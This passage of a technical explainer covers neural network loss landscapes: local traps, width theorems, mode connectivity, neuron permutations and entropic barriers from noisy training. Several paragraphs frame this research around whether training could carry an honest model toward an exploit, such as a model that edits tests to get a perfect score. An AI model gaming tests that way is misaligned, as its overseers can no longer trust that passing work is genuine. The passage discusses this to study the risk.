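The result for two spare neurons is less certain than the table suggests. In a comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report that plain gradient descent reached the perfect solution from 77.50% of starts at K = 19, compared with 99.63% in the table above. For K = 18 they give 59.29%, 64.18% and 57.50% in three places. With 10,000 starts, chance would account for differences of about one percentage point. Neither the main text nor the appendices explains these discrepancies, and Huang's thesis repeats the 99.63% without the 77.50%.

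The thesis counts a loss below 0.001 as perfect, and a higher loss as a trap only if the weights have almost stopped changing. Different cut-offs or shorter runs could produce such a gap, but that is a guess. Two results give some support to the higher figure. Final losses at K = 19 are concentrated near zero, and 99.48% of runs succeeded when the student also trained the weights that combine its neurons' outputs. In every version of the numbers, more runs succeed with each added neuron, but no version supports the paper's remark that nearly all runs succeed with a single extra neuron.

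### More dimensions without spare neurons

Training gets stuck more often as student and teacher networks grow together, although a simple version of the case against barriers predicts that networks with more parameters should get stuck less. Huang and colleagues found that training succeeded from 98.82% of starts with 6 neurons in each network, 66.38% with 10, 21.81% with 15 and 5.21% with 20. Giving the student one more neuron than its teacher raised the success rate, but it still fell from 99.74% when the teacher had 8 neurons to 44.24% when it had 19.

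Adding inputs also increases the number of parameters, but it does not remove the traps. The equations for the critical points do not contain the number of inputs. In simulations with 196, 392 and 784 inputs, the number of weights in the student increased from 3,332 to 13,328, but the same families of traps appeared at roughly the same losses. Having more neurons than the task needs is what helps in these networks, and the total number of dimensions is a poor guide to that.

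Spare neurons also need enough freedom to change their weights. In one set of runs, every student neuron's weight vector had a fixed length. With two spare neurons, even the best of these runs ended at a loss of about 0.355, because the surplus neurons could not shrink to zero and kept adding unwanted output. A stricter rule also kept the student's weight vectors perpendicular to one another. This prevents compensation and so rules out the traps described above, but the 17-neuron student still learned almost nothing and typically finished with a loss near 0.22.

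The noise in SGD does not necessarily help it escape these traps. Huang and colleagues showed that SGD with a fresh example at every step follows the same course as exact gradient descent if the step size shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so in that limit it gets stuck in the same traps. With larger steps, escape would depend on the height and width of the barriers. Huang explored this by stretching a chain of points between two equivalent copies of a trap and letting the intermediate points slide downhill. With 17 neurons, the chain still crossed clear barriers, but with 18, much of it often fell towards the perfect solution, leaving only tiny rises near its ends. The surviving traps may therefore be narrow enough for noise to matter, but the method was sensitive to numerical settings, and Huang treats the result as exploratory.

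### A trap that no number of neurons removes

Adding a few neurons does not always remove the traps, although the 17-neuron teacher might suggest that it does. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this in October 2026 for networks of the same general type. They constructed a teacher with three neurons and two inputs for which every student with three or more neurons has a trap. The trap remains even if the student can also adjust how strongly each neuron counts towards the output. Language models played a large part in finding the proofs, which have formal versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

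Another of their theorems may explain why extra width helps so little here. If the networks have two inputs, then at any critical point where all the student's neurons contribute positively, those neurons point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. At such a point, a million-neuron student learning from this three-neuron teacher uses at most six directions, so most of its neurons duplicate others.

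Zimmermann and colleagues removed the trap with a much smaller change, a linear skip connection that sends a weighted sum of the inputs directly to the output. With two inputs, this adds two parameters. They proved that if the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane, its neurons all contribute positively, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, no trap remains among students whose neurons have no negative contributions.

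The identity ReLU(−z) + z = ReLU(z) makes this less surprising. A reversed neuron is wrong only in its linear term, which a skip connection can correct exactly, so a student with a reversed neuron and the right skip connection is a perfect solution. The two new parameters add a direction in which the loss can fall, while extra neurons may not, however many are added.

The theorem shows that the trap exists at every width, which refutes the claim that sufficient width removes all traps. It does not show how often training reaches the trap, whose basin could become tiny in wide networks. Training may therefore still seldom get trapped when the network is wide.

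*The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) cites similar results for deeper networks. Several groups proved that deep nonlinear networks always have traps, under assumptions that some realistic networks satisfy. The nonlinearity is essential, because Kawaguchi had shown that in a deep network without nonlinear functions such as ReLU, every local minimum is a global one.

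One kind of trap is easy to build in a ReLU network whose last hidden layer has any width. Every neuron in that layer gets a negative offset large enough to make its output zero on all the training examples, and the network's constant output is set to the average of the correct answers. A small change to any weight leaves these neurons at zero, and changing the constant output only increases the loss, so this is a trap by the definition used here. But the usual random starting weights are very unlikely to switch off a whole wide layer, so this is another trap that may matter little for training.

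Cooper also found large sets of critical points that may not be minima, but existing theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent will avoid them. They occur in fully connected networks with at least four layers of weights and a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. When all the weights in certain layers are zero, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and the rest are zero. No direction has negative curvature, so Lee and colleagues' theorem about escaping saddles does not apply. Frye and colleagues had suspected such points from their numerical searches, and Cooper showed that they follow from the structure of the network.

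### What very wide networks guarantee

Several theorems guarantee that training succeeds, or at least that a downhill path exists, in networks that are wide enough. The required width depends on the number of training examples, n, and Cooper distinguishes three ranges. In the range she regards as the most realistic, the number of parameters is comparable to n and the layers are about √n wide, which is about a thousand neurons for a million examples. The theorems about paths apply when the layers are wider than n. The strongest convergence theorems require a width that grows as a power of n, far beyond any network in practical use when she wrote.

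The strongest theorems rely on the fact that in an extremely wide network, each weight needs to change only very slightly to fit the data. For changes that small, the network's output is almost a linear function of its parameters:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here f(θ) is the output for one example and θ₀ is the random starting point. If the output is linear in the parameters, the squared error is convex, so it has no traps. If the gradients for the different examples are also linearly independent, the minimum error is zero and the error shrinks exponentially during gradient descent. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime, after the table of inner products between the gradients of different examples. That table stays almost constant during training.

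These theorems show that gradient descent reaches zero loss without getting stuck, and they give an explicit bound on how long it takes. But they assume that the network barely changes during training. Its hidden neurons respond to inputs almost as they did at the random start, and training mostly learns how to combine them. Practical networks develop new internal features, so the linear approximation behind these theorems no longer holds for them.

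Another group of theorems covers networks whose neurons move substantially during training, but only in the limit of infinite width. In this mean-field limit, the network is described by a distribution that gives the share of neurons with each possible setting of the weights. The output is an average over this distribution and is therefore linear in it, so the squared loss is convex in the distribution even though it is not convex in the weights of any single neuron. If the starting distribution covers all directions and some further conditions hold, training that converges must converge to the lowest loss.

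As Huang and colleagues point out, the mean-field theorems give little guidance on how wide a finite network has to be. The theorems are also consistent with the trap that persists at every width, because they assume that the neurons initially point in every direction, while all the neurons at that trap point in at most six.

The remaining theorems are about paths within sublevel sets, the sets of all parameter settings at or below a given loss. If every sublevel set is connected, the landscape has no spurious valleys. Freeman and Bruna, among the first to study this for ReLU networks, proved that with one hidden layer, the rise in loss needed to get from one solution to another tends to zero as the width increases, at a rate that depends on the data. Later work, which Cooper cites, proved that sublevel sets are connected in several cases where layers have more neurons than there are training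 examples.

The case of one hidden layer shows where that width comes from. On n training examples, each hidden neuron produces a list of n outputs. With at least n neurons, n of these lists are usually linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can match any set of correct answers exactly. The loss is convex in the weights that combine the neurons, so moving those weights in a straight line towards the exact fit never increases the loss. In the teacher-student problems above, the loss is averaged over infinitely many inputs, so no finite student is wide enough for this argument to apply.

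A loss landscape with a connected sublevel set can still have flat regions that trap gradient descent. In the network whose last hidden layer is switched off, those neurons output nothing, so setting their output weights to zero leaves the loss unchanged. The hidden weights can then be changed freely until the neurons respond usefully, and the output weights can be fitted last. If the layer is wide enough, the loss never rises along this route and ends at zero. Gradient descent cannot start along the route because the gradient is zero where it begins.

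### Reaching a solution without choosing it

Even where the guarantees hold, many networks can share the lowest loss. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that if a network of smooth neurons has one output and more parameters than examples, its zero-loss solutions, if there are any, typically form a surface. The surface's dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of examples. With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, it has 990,000 dimensions. At a typical point on this surface, the Hessian has 10,000 positive eigenvalues and 990,000 zero eigenvalues, so the training data constrain only 1% of the independent directions.

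All the networks on this surface give the same outputs on the training examples, but they can behave very differently on other inputs. If the intended behaviour and an exploit both achieve zero loss, both are on the surface, and a theorem that training reaches zero loss does not determine which one training finds. The neural tangent kernel regime is a partial exception, because the network there behaves approximately like a linear model. Plain gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point, so the outcome is predictable.

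The theorems don't establish that training will lead to an exploit even when the exploit has a lower loss than the intended behaviour, as in the earlier example of an honest model that could reach a perfect score by editing the tests. Where sublevel sets are connected, some path leads from the honest model to the lowest loss without the loss increasing. But that path might end at a model that solves all the tasks honestly, since such a model, if the network can represent one, has the lowest loss too. The convergence theorems are even less informative about this case because they assume a random starting point, while the honest model has already been trained.

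## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

The theorems that guarantee a path between solutions apply only to networks far wider than practical ones, so researchers have looked for paths by experiment. They train a network twice from different random starts, which gives two parameter settings with similarly low loss, and then search for a path between them along which the loss stays low. The loss usually rises along the straight line, but in 2018 two groups independently reported that they could usually find a curved path where it stays low. Researchers call this finding mode connectivity, where "mode" means a trained solution.

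### Training the bend of a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, kept the two trained networks fixed and trained the route between them. Their simplest route consists of two straight segments that meet at a bend. The bend is a complete parameter setting for the same network, so for a network with a million parameters it has a million adjustable coordinates. If A and B are the trained networks and C is the bend, the route is:

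φ(t) = (1 − 2t)A + 2tC, for t from 0 to ½

φ(t) = (2 − 2t)C + (2t − 1)B, for t from ½ to 1

At each step, the procedure picks a random t, computes the loss gradient of the network φ(t) and moves C to lower that loss, keeping A and B fixed. Over many steps, this reduces the average loss along the route. Garipov and colleagues also used a smooth curve, (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B, which bends toward C but does not pass through it.

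A single bend in the path can greatly lower the barrier in the circular trench from earlier, where the loss is (x² + y² − 1)². The straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) has a barrier of 1. With two straight segments that meet on the y-axis, the average loss is lowest when they meet at about y = 1.22, and the barrier is then 0.25. The best smooth curve with one bend lowers it to about 0.05. Neither route follows the circle exactly, so a small barrier on a simple curve doesn't rule out a path with none.

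The table gives the results for image classifiers. VGG and ResNet are families of deep networks, and ResNets have extra connections that skip layers. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object. The loss is the training loss, including a small penalty on large weights. For the ends of each path, the table gives the value for the worse of the two networks.

| Network and images | Loss at the ends | Highest loss on the line | Highest loss on the smooth curve | Test error at the ends | Highest error on the line | Highest error on the smooth curve |
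|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.66 | 0.024 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.57 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.94 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

In the middle of the line, the VGG network for CIFAR-10 is no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. On the curve, its loss never exceeds the loss at the ends. Garipov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that predicts the next word of a text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing among, was 79 at the ends, reached 616 on the line and stayed below 85 on the curve.

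Some low-error paths are trivial. In a ReLU network with n layers, multiplying all the weights by a positive number t and the biases in layer i by tⁱ multiplies the outputs by tⁿ, so the same class still scores highest. We can therefore shrink one network almost to zero and grow the other from there with hardly any change in accuracy. But the loss rises along the way, because shrinking the outputs makes the predicted class probabilities more nearly equal.

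The loss stays low along the trained curves and the networks on them make different predictions, so these curves are not of this kind. Garipov and colleagues checked that the predictions differ by pooling them, which reduces errors only if the networks make different mistakes. Pooling the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network at least 40% of the way along the curve worked as well as pooling the predictions of the networks at the two ends.

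The low-loss paths are not unique either. Two searches between the same pair of VGG networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 units apart, while the two networks were 50 units apart. The low-loss region must therefore be much broader than a single path.

### Relaxing a chain of networks

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues adapted a method that chemists use to study how molecules change shape. The method starts with a chain of intermediate networks, called pivots, spaced along the straight line between the two trained networks. Each pivot then moves toward lower loss as if springs connected it to its neighbours.

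In a simple chain of this kind, weak springs let the pivots slide away from high-loss regions, so the highest part of the path goes unexamined, while stiff springs pull the chain tight and drag it across corners where the loss is high. The nudged elastic band method avoids both problems by letting the loss gradient move each pivot only at right angles to the chain and the springs move it only along the chain. Draxler and colleagues found no single spring stiffness that worked everywhere, so they dropped the springs and respaced the pivots at every step.

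They used an automated version, AutoNEB, which also measures the loss at nine points between neighbouring pivots and inserts a new pivot where the loss is too high. Without such checks, a chain can look like a low-loss path even when the loss between its pivots is high. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) had applied the elastic band to a network with 136 weights. The valleys there curved so sharply that the loss was much higher between neighbouring pivots than at the pivots themselves.

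For each type of network, Draxler and colleagues trained ten copies from different random starts. If one path joins network A to B and another joins B to C, following both gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the higher of the two paths' maximums. Nine low-loss paths can therefore be enough to connect all ten networks, and a detour through a third network can replace a poor direct path between two others.

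On CIFAR-10, the average training loss of a 20-layer ResNet rose from 0.016 at the ends of a path to 0.032 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose only from 8.5% to 8.9%. The rise was larger for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, where training loss went from 0.043 to 0.298 and test error from 30.3% to 32.4%. That network reaches a loss of 0.298 about halfway through ordinary training.

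"Essentially no barriers" is a fair description when the rises in loss are compared with the loss of an untrained network, but it is less apt as a claim that gradient descent can follow these paths. Even a rise of 0.016 would stop exact gradient descent at a true minimum, though noise might carry SGD over it. However, AutoNEB can miss the lowest path, so the measured rises are upper limits, and the true ones may be smaller or zero.

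Both groups found that larger networks had lower barriers. When Garipov and colleagues widened the layers of a six-layer network, the gap between the ends of the curve and its worst point shrank. In the experiments of Draxler and colleagues, increasing depth lowered the barriers even more than increasing width.

### Two neurons in a different order

Reordering hidden neurons changes the network's parameters but not its output. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits. Even if two training runs learned exactly the same set of neurons, they would almost certainly put them in different orders.

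A network with two ReLU neurons and no offsets is enough to show what happens when one averages two such copies. Its output is:

a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x)

Suppose the correct output is 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. One solution has w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1, so the first neuron handles the positive input and the second handles the negative one. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, which computes the same function. But averaging the two solutions makes w₁ and w₂ zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. The mean squared error is 0 at both solutions and 1 at the midpoint of the line between them.

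No path between the two copies removes this barrier completely. To get from 1 to −1, w₁ must pass through zero, where the first neuron outputs 0. The second neuron can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1 for the other, and the mean squared error is at least 0.5.

With a third neuron, the first two can swap places while the loss stays at zero. The third neuron starts with an output weight of zero, so its input weight can move to −1 without changing the network's output. It can then gradually take over from the second neuron, with its output weight rising as the second's falls. The second neuron is now idle, so it can move to w₂ = 1 and take over from the first in the same way. Finally, the first moves to −1 and takes over from the third.

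Draxler and colleagues describe the same manoeuvre in a slightly larger network and suggest that such spare capacity may explain the low-loss paths they found. They also cite an earlier experiment by Ballard and colleagues, who found high barriers in a network with three hidden neurons. The barriers disappeared when they added more neurons. As with the traps in small networks, spare neurons matter more here than the number of dimensions itself.

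### Matching the neurons before drawing the line

The two-neuron example suggests that straight-line barriers may come mostly from mismatched neuron ordering rather than from differences in what the networks have learned. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, for sufficiently wide networks, almost no barrier remains on the straight line between nearly any two SGD solutions once their neurons are suitably ordered.

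*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of this claim. The weakest requires only that each pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them. The conjecture as originally stated is stronger and implies that chains of straight, low-loss segments already connect the networks before any reordering.

Testing the conjecture requires a good ordering of the neurons, and there are far too many orderings to try one by one. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presented three algorithms for finding one. The weight-matching algorithm pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other so that the paired weights are as similar as possible overall. For a single layer, this is a standard assignment problem that can be solved quickly. Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming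 weights of the next, so the algorithm revisits the layers until the pairing stops changing. In the two-neuron example, it would undo the swap and remove the barrier.

Ainsworth and colleagues used these algorithms to match large ResNets in seconds to minutes, then joined them by straight lines with no barrier. They failed with narrow networks and concluded that neuron order is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it. Kiss and colleagues note that the successes depended on layers 16 to 32 times wider than usual and on a particular method of normalising signals inside the network. Jordan and colleagues later removed the need for that method. When Kiss and colleagues matched 20-layer ResNets at standard and double width, the barriers remained large.

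The evidence so far supports the conjecture, which covers only very wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, either matching the neurons is not enough to produce a low-loss path or the algorithms fail to find the right ordering. Researchers can't tell which from a failed search, because they can't check every ordering.

Kiss and colleagues found that test accuracy can also rise along the line between matched networks. At 16 times the standard width, it rose slightly near each end before falling towards the middle. A tenth of the way along, it was on average 0.18 percentage points higher than at the nearer end. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no improvement, so the gain depends on moving towards another trained network. These accuracy peaks are not barriers, and because they were measured on new images, they don't show that the training loss falls there.

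Matching is also limited because it joins network A to a reordered copy of B, and there may be no level path from that copy to B itself, as the two-neuron example showed. Zhao and colleagues proved something similar for networks with invertible weight matrices and no nonlinear functions. The determinant of an invertible matrix is never zero, so it can't change sign along a continuous path of such matrices. This splits the zero-loss solutions into separate pieces, and swapping two neurons moves a solution from one piece to another because it flips the sign.

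To produce a given *behaviour*, training needs to reach only one of the many reordered copies of a network, because they all behave the same way. This supports the researchers who doubt that barriers matter.

### Transformers, image generators and picture-caption models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have symmetries beyond reordering neurons. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to a shared vector, the residual stream. Once the network is in a suitable standard form, rotating this vector and adjusting the weights that read and write it to match leaves the output unchanged. There are infinitely many such rotations, and reordering neurons can't undo most of them.

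Theus and colleagues took these rotations into account in 2025. As Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, the 2025 procedure rewrites both transformers in a standard form, then searches for the rotation and the order of neurons and attention heads that best align them. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words.) Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues with the first straight-line connections between transformers. However, a barrier of about 0.4 remained on a collection of books.

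Zhang and colleagues combined this alignment with a trained bend like that of Garipov and colleagues. They trained GPT-2-type models with about 30 million parameters on five text collections. After alignment, the straight line between two models trained by the same method had a barrier of 0.18 to 0.45, depending on the method and the text. With the bend, the barrier was 0.01 to 0.06. A barrier of 0.45 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) by about 36% compared with the ends of the path, and a barrier of 0.06 lowers it by about 6%.

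Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the search to two other kinds of model, one that generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step and one that learns to match photographs with captions. They trained two networks of each kind and gradually changed the first into the second. At each step they moved the weights of some layers slightly towards those of the second network, rescaled the weights and retrained until the loss was low again. The rescaling was necessary because mixing two unrelated sets of weights shrinks their spread, which makes further training harder.

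The walk succeeded for both models, but only with careful choices of method. Moving all the layers at once failed, so the researchers worked through them in an order that followed the flow of data. Retraining with SGD also failed, while Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, kept the loss low. Some layers stopped short of their targets, so the path ends near the second network rather than at it. The experiment used only one pair of networks for each kind of model, so it shows that such paths can exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

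### Solutions that different optimisers choose

Most of these experiments connect networks trained with the same optimiser. Zhang and colleagues tested whether low-loss paths also connect networks trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, to networks trained with the newer Muon. Before each step, AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, while Muon rescales it for a whole weight matrix at a time.

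AdamW and Muon also shrink the weights slightly during training, which affects which solutions they can reach. According to earlier theory, AdamW can converge only to solutions in which no single weight exceeds a certain limit. Muon's limit applies to the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. A solution can be small by one measure and large by the other.

Zhang and colleagues used this difference to prove that two optimisers can select solutions with a barrier between them. They extended the two-neuron example above, keeping the two ReLU neurons without offsets but using d pairs of opposite vectors as inputs, all with non-zero correct outputs. A neuron can respond to at most one vector in each pair, so the two neurons have to divide every pair between them, which they can do in 2^d ways.

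A neuron moving from one division to another must pass through a point where it responds to neither vector in some pair. The other neuron can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs zero where it should not. The loss there is at least ½ in this construction. Zhang and colleagues chose the data so that AdamW's limit allows a different division from Muon's. Every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution therefore crosses a barrier. Two solutions from the same optimiser have a zero-loss path between them, after reordering if necessary.

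This proof shows that the choice of optimiser can determine which side of a barrier training ends on. It covers only networks with two hidden neurons, so it gives no reason to expect such barriers in large networks. In a wide enough network of the same type, all zero-loss solutions are connected, although the regions that the two limits allow may still not touch.

In an experiment with GPT-2 models of about 50 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues connected an AdamW solution to a Muon solution by a path. On text the models had not trained on, the loss at seven points along the path was 3.51, 3.53, 3.55, 3.53, 3.55, 3.52 and 3.48. By the usual formula, the barrier is only about 0.055. The Muon solution has the lower loss, but the path to it from the AdamW solution first climbs by 0.04. If the training loss has the same shape, gradient descent from the AdamW solution would not follow this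 path, though it might find another.

Zhang and colleagues measured stable rank, which describes how evenly a weight matrix stretches vectors in different directions. It rose steadily along the path, from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. The path therefore includes low-loss networks with intermediate stable ranks, which neither optimiser typically produces.

### A search that knows both ends

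Every method described here starts with two trained networks. Garipov and colleagues fix the ends of a curve at the two networks, Draxler and colleagues connect them with a chain, and Yao and colleagues repeatedly move one network's weights towards the other's. Ordinary training uses only the gradient at its current position, not the location of another solution. A successful search therefore proves that a low-loss path exists, but not that training would follow it.

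Even when a path leads to a better solution, its slope may give gradient descent little guidance. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* traced paths from local minima to a global minimum in the network with 136 weights. Along these paths, the loss was flat and slightly bumpy most of the way and dropped steeply only near the end. The paper describes such a landscape as extremely difficult for any method based on gradient descent.

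Failing to find a low-loss path proves even less. Before 2018, Freeman and Bruna had tried to connect CIFAR-10 image classifiers with a different algorithm, but they had difficulty finding paths along which the networks reached 80% accuracy. The two 2018 methods later found low-loss paths on the same dataset, though between newer network designs. A failed search is therefore not reliable evidence that a barrier separates a model's intended behaviour from an exploit.

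The choice of networks also limits the evidence. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) point out in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that most landscape studies use image classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The two networks that a path connects have nearly always been trained on the same examples for the same task, and they reach a similar loss. Draxler and colleagues found that at most 70% of the images that one deep network misclassified were also misclassified by another, but both networks were still trained to predict the same labels.

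Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found an extreme case of high barriers between similar solutions. He trained 50 small transformers to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, into two classes. Any two of the trained models agreed on more than 98.8% of the curves, but the straight line between their unaligned weights crossed a barrier for all 1,225 pairs. On average, the worst mixture of weights on a line misclassified 56% of the curves, which is no better than guessing.

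That agreement is weak evidence that the models are similar, because models that are each right about 99% of the time must agree on at least about 98% of the answers. Stronger evidence is that the first layer in all 50 models attended mainly to the prime-numbered terms of the input sequence, which determine all the others. Konda did not try to match neurons between the models, so much of the barrier may come from differences in the order of the neurons.

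An honest model and one that edits the tests differ more than these pairs do, because they produce different outputs by different means. A low-loss path between two honest models is therefore weak evidence for a low-loss path from an honest model to one that cheats. Pairs of networks that rely on different features of the same data provide a closer comparison, but we first need to ask why training stays where it is even when a low-loss path is available.

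## Why training does not follow the connecting paths

A training run settles near one solution and rarely visits the paths connecting it to others, as Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) point out in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. The level circle described earlier shows part of the reason, which is that no gradient pushes the parameters along it. But SGD is noisy, and the lack of a gradient doesn't explain why the noise fails to carry the parameters gradually along a path where the loss hardly changes.

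### How early a run commits to a region

Frankle and colleagues measured how early in training the region where a run ends up is determined. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end on its own random ordering of the data. They then looked for a barrier in the error rate on the straight line between the finished copies, using the 2% tolerance mentioned earlier. The copies share only their starting weights if k is zero, and share more of their training as k grows.

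The table gives the smallest k at which the barrier disappeared. An epoch is one pass through the training data. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network | Images | No barrier from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
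| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Frankle and colleagues ran a control for training time and found that the shorter time left for later copies to drift apart did not explain why they end in the same region. After step 2,000, then, the order of the data no longer affects which region a ResNet-20 ends in, but it still affects where in that region it stops.

At that point the network has completed only 3% of its training and still performs far worse than it eventually will. The run therefore settles into a region before it reaches a finished solution, and when it does reach one end of a connecting path, the other end is not equally open to it.

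The experiment tests only straight lines between copies, so it does not show that copies made too early end up in disconnected regions. The curved paths described in the previous section connect even networks that share no training.

Copies can separate even without noise in the data order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same batches in the same order, but changed one copy slightly at the split. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to leave a barrier between the finished networks, but the same change made later was not. So the landscape itself separates neighbouring starting points early in training, much as the tilt in the circular example sends two points on either side of the x-axis round opposite sides of the peak.

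Commitment to a region is also a matter of degree. Kwok and colleagues found that a larger disturbance could still divert networks that ordinary training noise no longer could. Pre-trained networks starting on a new task were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones, but their stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training reduced it for some language models. A trained model may therefore leave its region when its training objective changes.

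### Noise on a level valley floor

Di Carlo and colleagues propose that noise itself keeps a network in place. Their toy model has two parameters:

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The loss is zero everywhere on the line x = 0, so this line is the floor of a level valley. The positive function g(y) is the curvature across the valley, which can vary with y. Without noise, x shrinks to zero, and then y stops changing.

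The noise in SGD can be modeled as random kicks of strength T, which physicists call the temperature. T is roughly proportional to η/B, the step size divided by the batch size, because larger steps amplify the noise and larger batches average more of it away. The kicks push x off the floor and the slope pulls it back, so the average of x² is T/g(y). Steeper walls therefore hold x closer to the floor.

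Whenever x is off the floor, the loss also has a slope in the y direction, ½ g′(y) x², where g′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley. If x jitters much faster than y moves, we can replace x² with its average:

average slope along the valley = ½ g′(y) · T/g(y) = (T/2) · g′(y)/g(y)

This is the slope of the function (T/2) ln g(y), so the parameter y moves as if the level floor had hills of that height, and it tends to move towards places where the walls are gentler. A stretch of high curvature that repels noisy training in this way is called an entropic barrier. The barrier disappears without noise, because T is then zero.

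Di Carlo and colleagues give the hill's height as T ln g(y) because they lose a factor of ½ when averaging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solve essentially the same model in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* and keep the ½. If the curvature rises tenfold along the path, the hill is therefore about 1.15T high, rather than the 2.3T from the first formula.

Suppose, for example, that the circular trench has the loss (1 + 9y²)(x² + y² − 1)². The loss is still zero everywhere on the circle, but the curvature across the trench is 8 at the left and right ends and 80 at the top and bottom. Over a long time, a noisy run spends about 32% as much time near the top as on an equal stretch near either end, so the difference in curvature would hardly confine it to the ends.

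In a large network, however, many directions can sharpen together, and their hills add up. The table assumes that curvature rises tenfold in every stiff direction, meaning every direction whose walls are steep enough to matter.

| Stiff directions | Height of the hill | Time at the sharpest point, relative to an equal stretch at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15T | 32% |
| 10 | 11.5T | 1 in 100,000 |
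| 100 | 115T | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |

Here, high dimension turns a negligible obstacle into one that noise practically never crosses, although high dimension is usually an argument against barriers. Di Carlo and colleagues stress that an entropic barrier makes a crossing extremely unlikely but not impossible.

The last column doesn't depend on T, because stronger noise raises the hill and strengthens the kicks that could carry the network over it in the same proportion. On a level path, more noise therefore speeds up the return to the ends but doesn't change the relative odds of being at the sharpest point. The amount of noise affects those odds only when the loss slopes along the path.

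Real SGD noise isn't equally strong in all directions, although the toy model assumes it is. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) argue in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* that near a minimum it is stronger in directions of higher curvature. If the noise across the valley grew in proportion to the curvature, steeper walls would no longer hold x closer to the floor. A tenfold rise in curvature would then produce a hill of 4.5T per direction instead of 1.15T, with T measured at the ends.

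One test of the effect used a network with 1,320 parameters, trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. Over 50 runs, SGD reached flatter solutions on average than a version whose noise had the same strength in each parameter but no correlation between parameters. This evidence is fairly rough because many small eigenvalues could not be distinguished from numerical error and had to be discarded.

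The preference for flat regions isn't universal either. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a 2026 review, notes that this preference can reverse when errors in the training labels make the noise uneven.

Even without noise, high curvature can also keep training away from a low-loss region. If the curvature in some direction exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the valley floor and lands further from it than before. With a step size of 0.1, training can't settle where any curvature exceeds 20, however low the loss is there.

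### Sharper ground along real paths

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for entropic barriers in real networks by training several copies of a Wide ResNet-16-4, a 16-layer image classifier with layers four times the usual width, on CIFAR-10. They joined pairs of copies with AutoNEB, which relaxes a chain of intermediate networks. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends. It fell between the first and second networks in the chain and then stayed about level.

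The curvature rose sharply towards the interior of the path, whether measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or by the sum of all its eigenvalues. The larger eigenvalues, estimated from 1,024 training examples, all shifted upwards together. This is the case in which the hills of many directions add up. Di Carlo and colleagues did not calculate the total height, so we don't know how many multiples of T it is.

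The curvature may rise partly because different methods produced the ends and the interior of each path. SGD trained the ends for 200 epochs, and its noise favours flat solutions. AutoNEB shaped the interior in refinement cycles of 5 or 10 epochs, minimising only the loss. We would expect such a search to find sharper regions even if flat ones lay nearby. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that the rise isn't a by-product of the falling loss, since the curvature keeps increasing where the loss is level, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the different methods.

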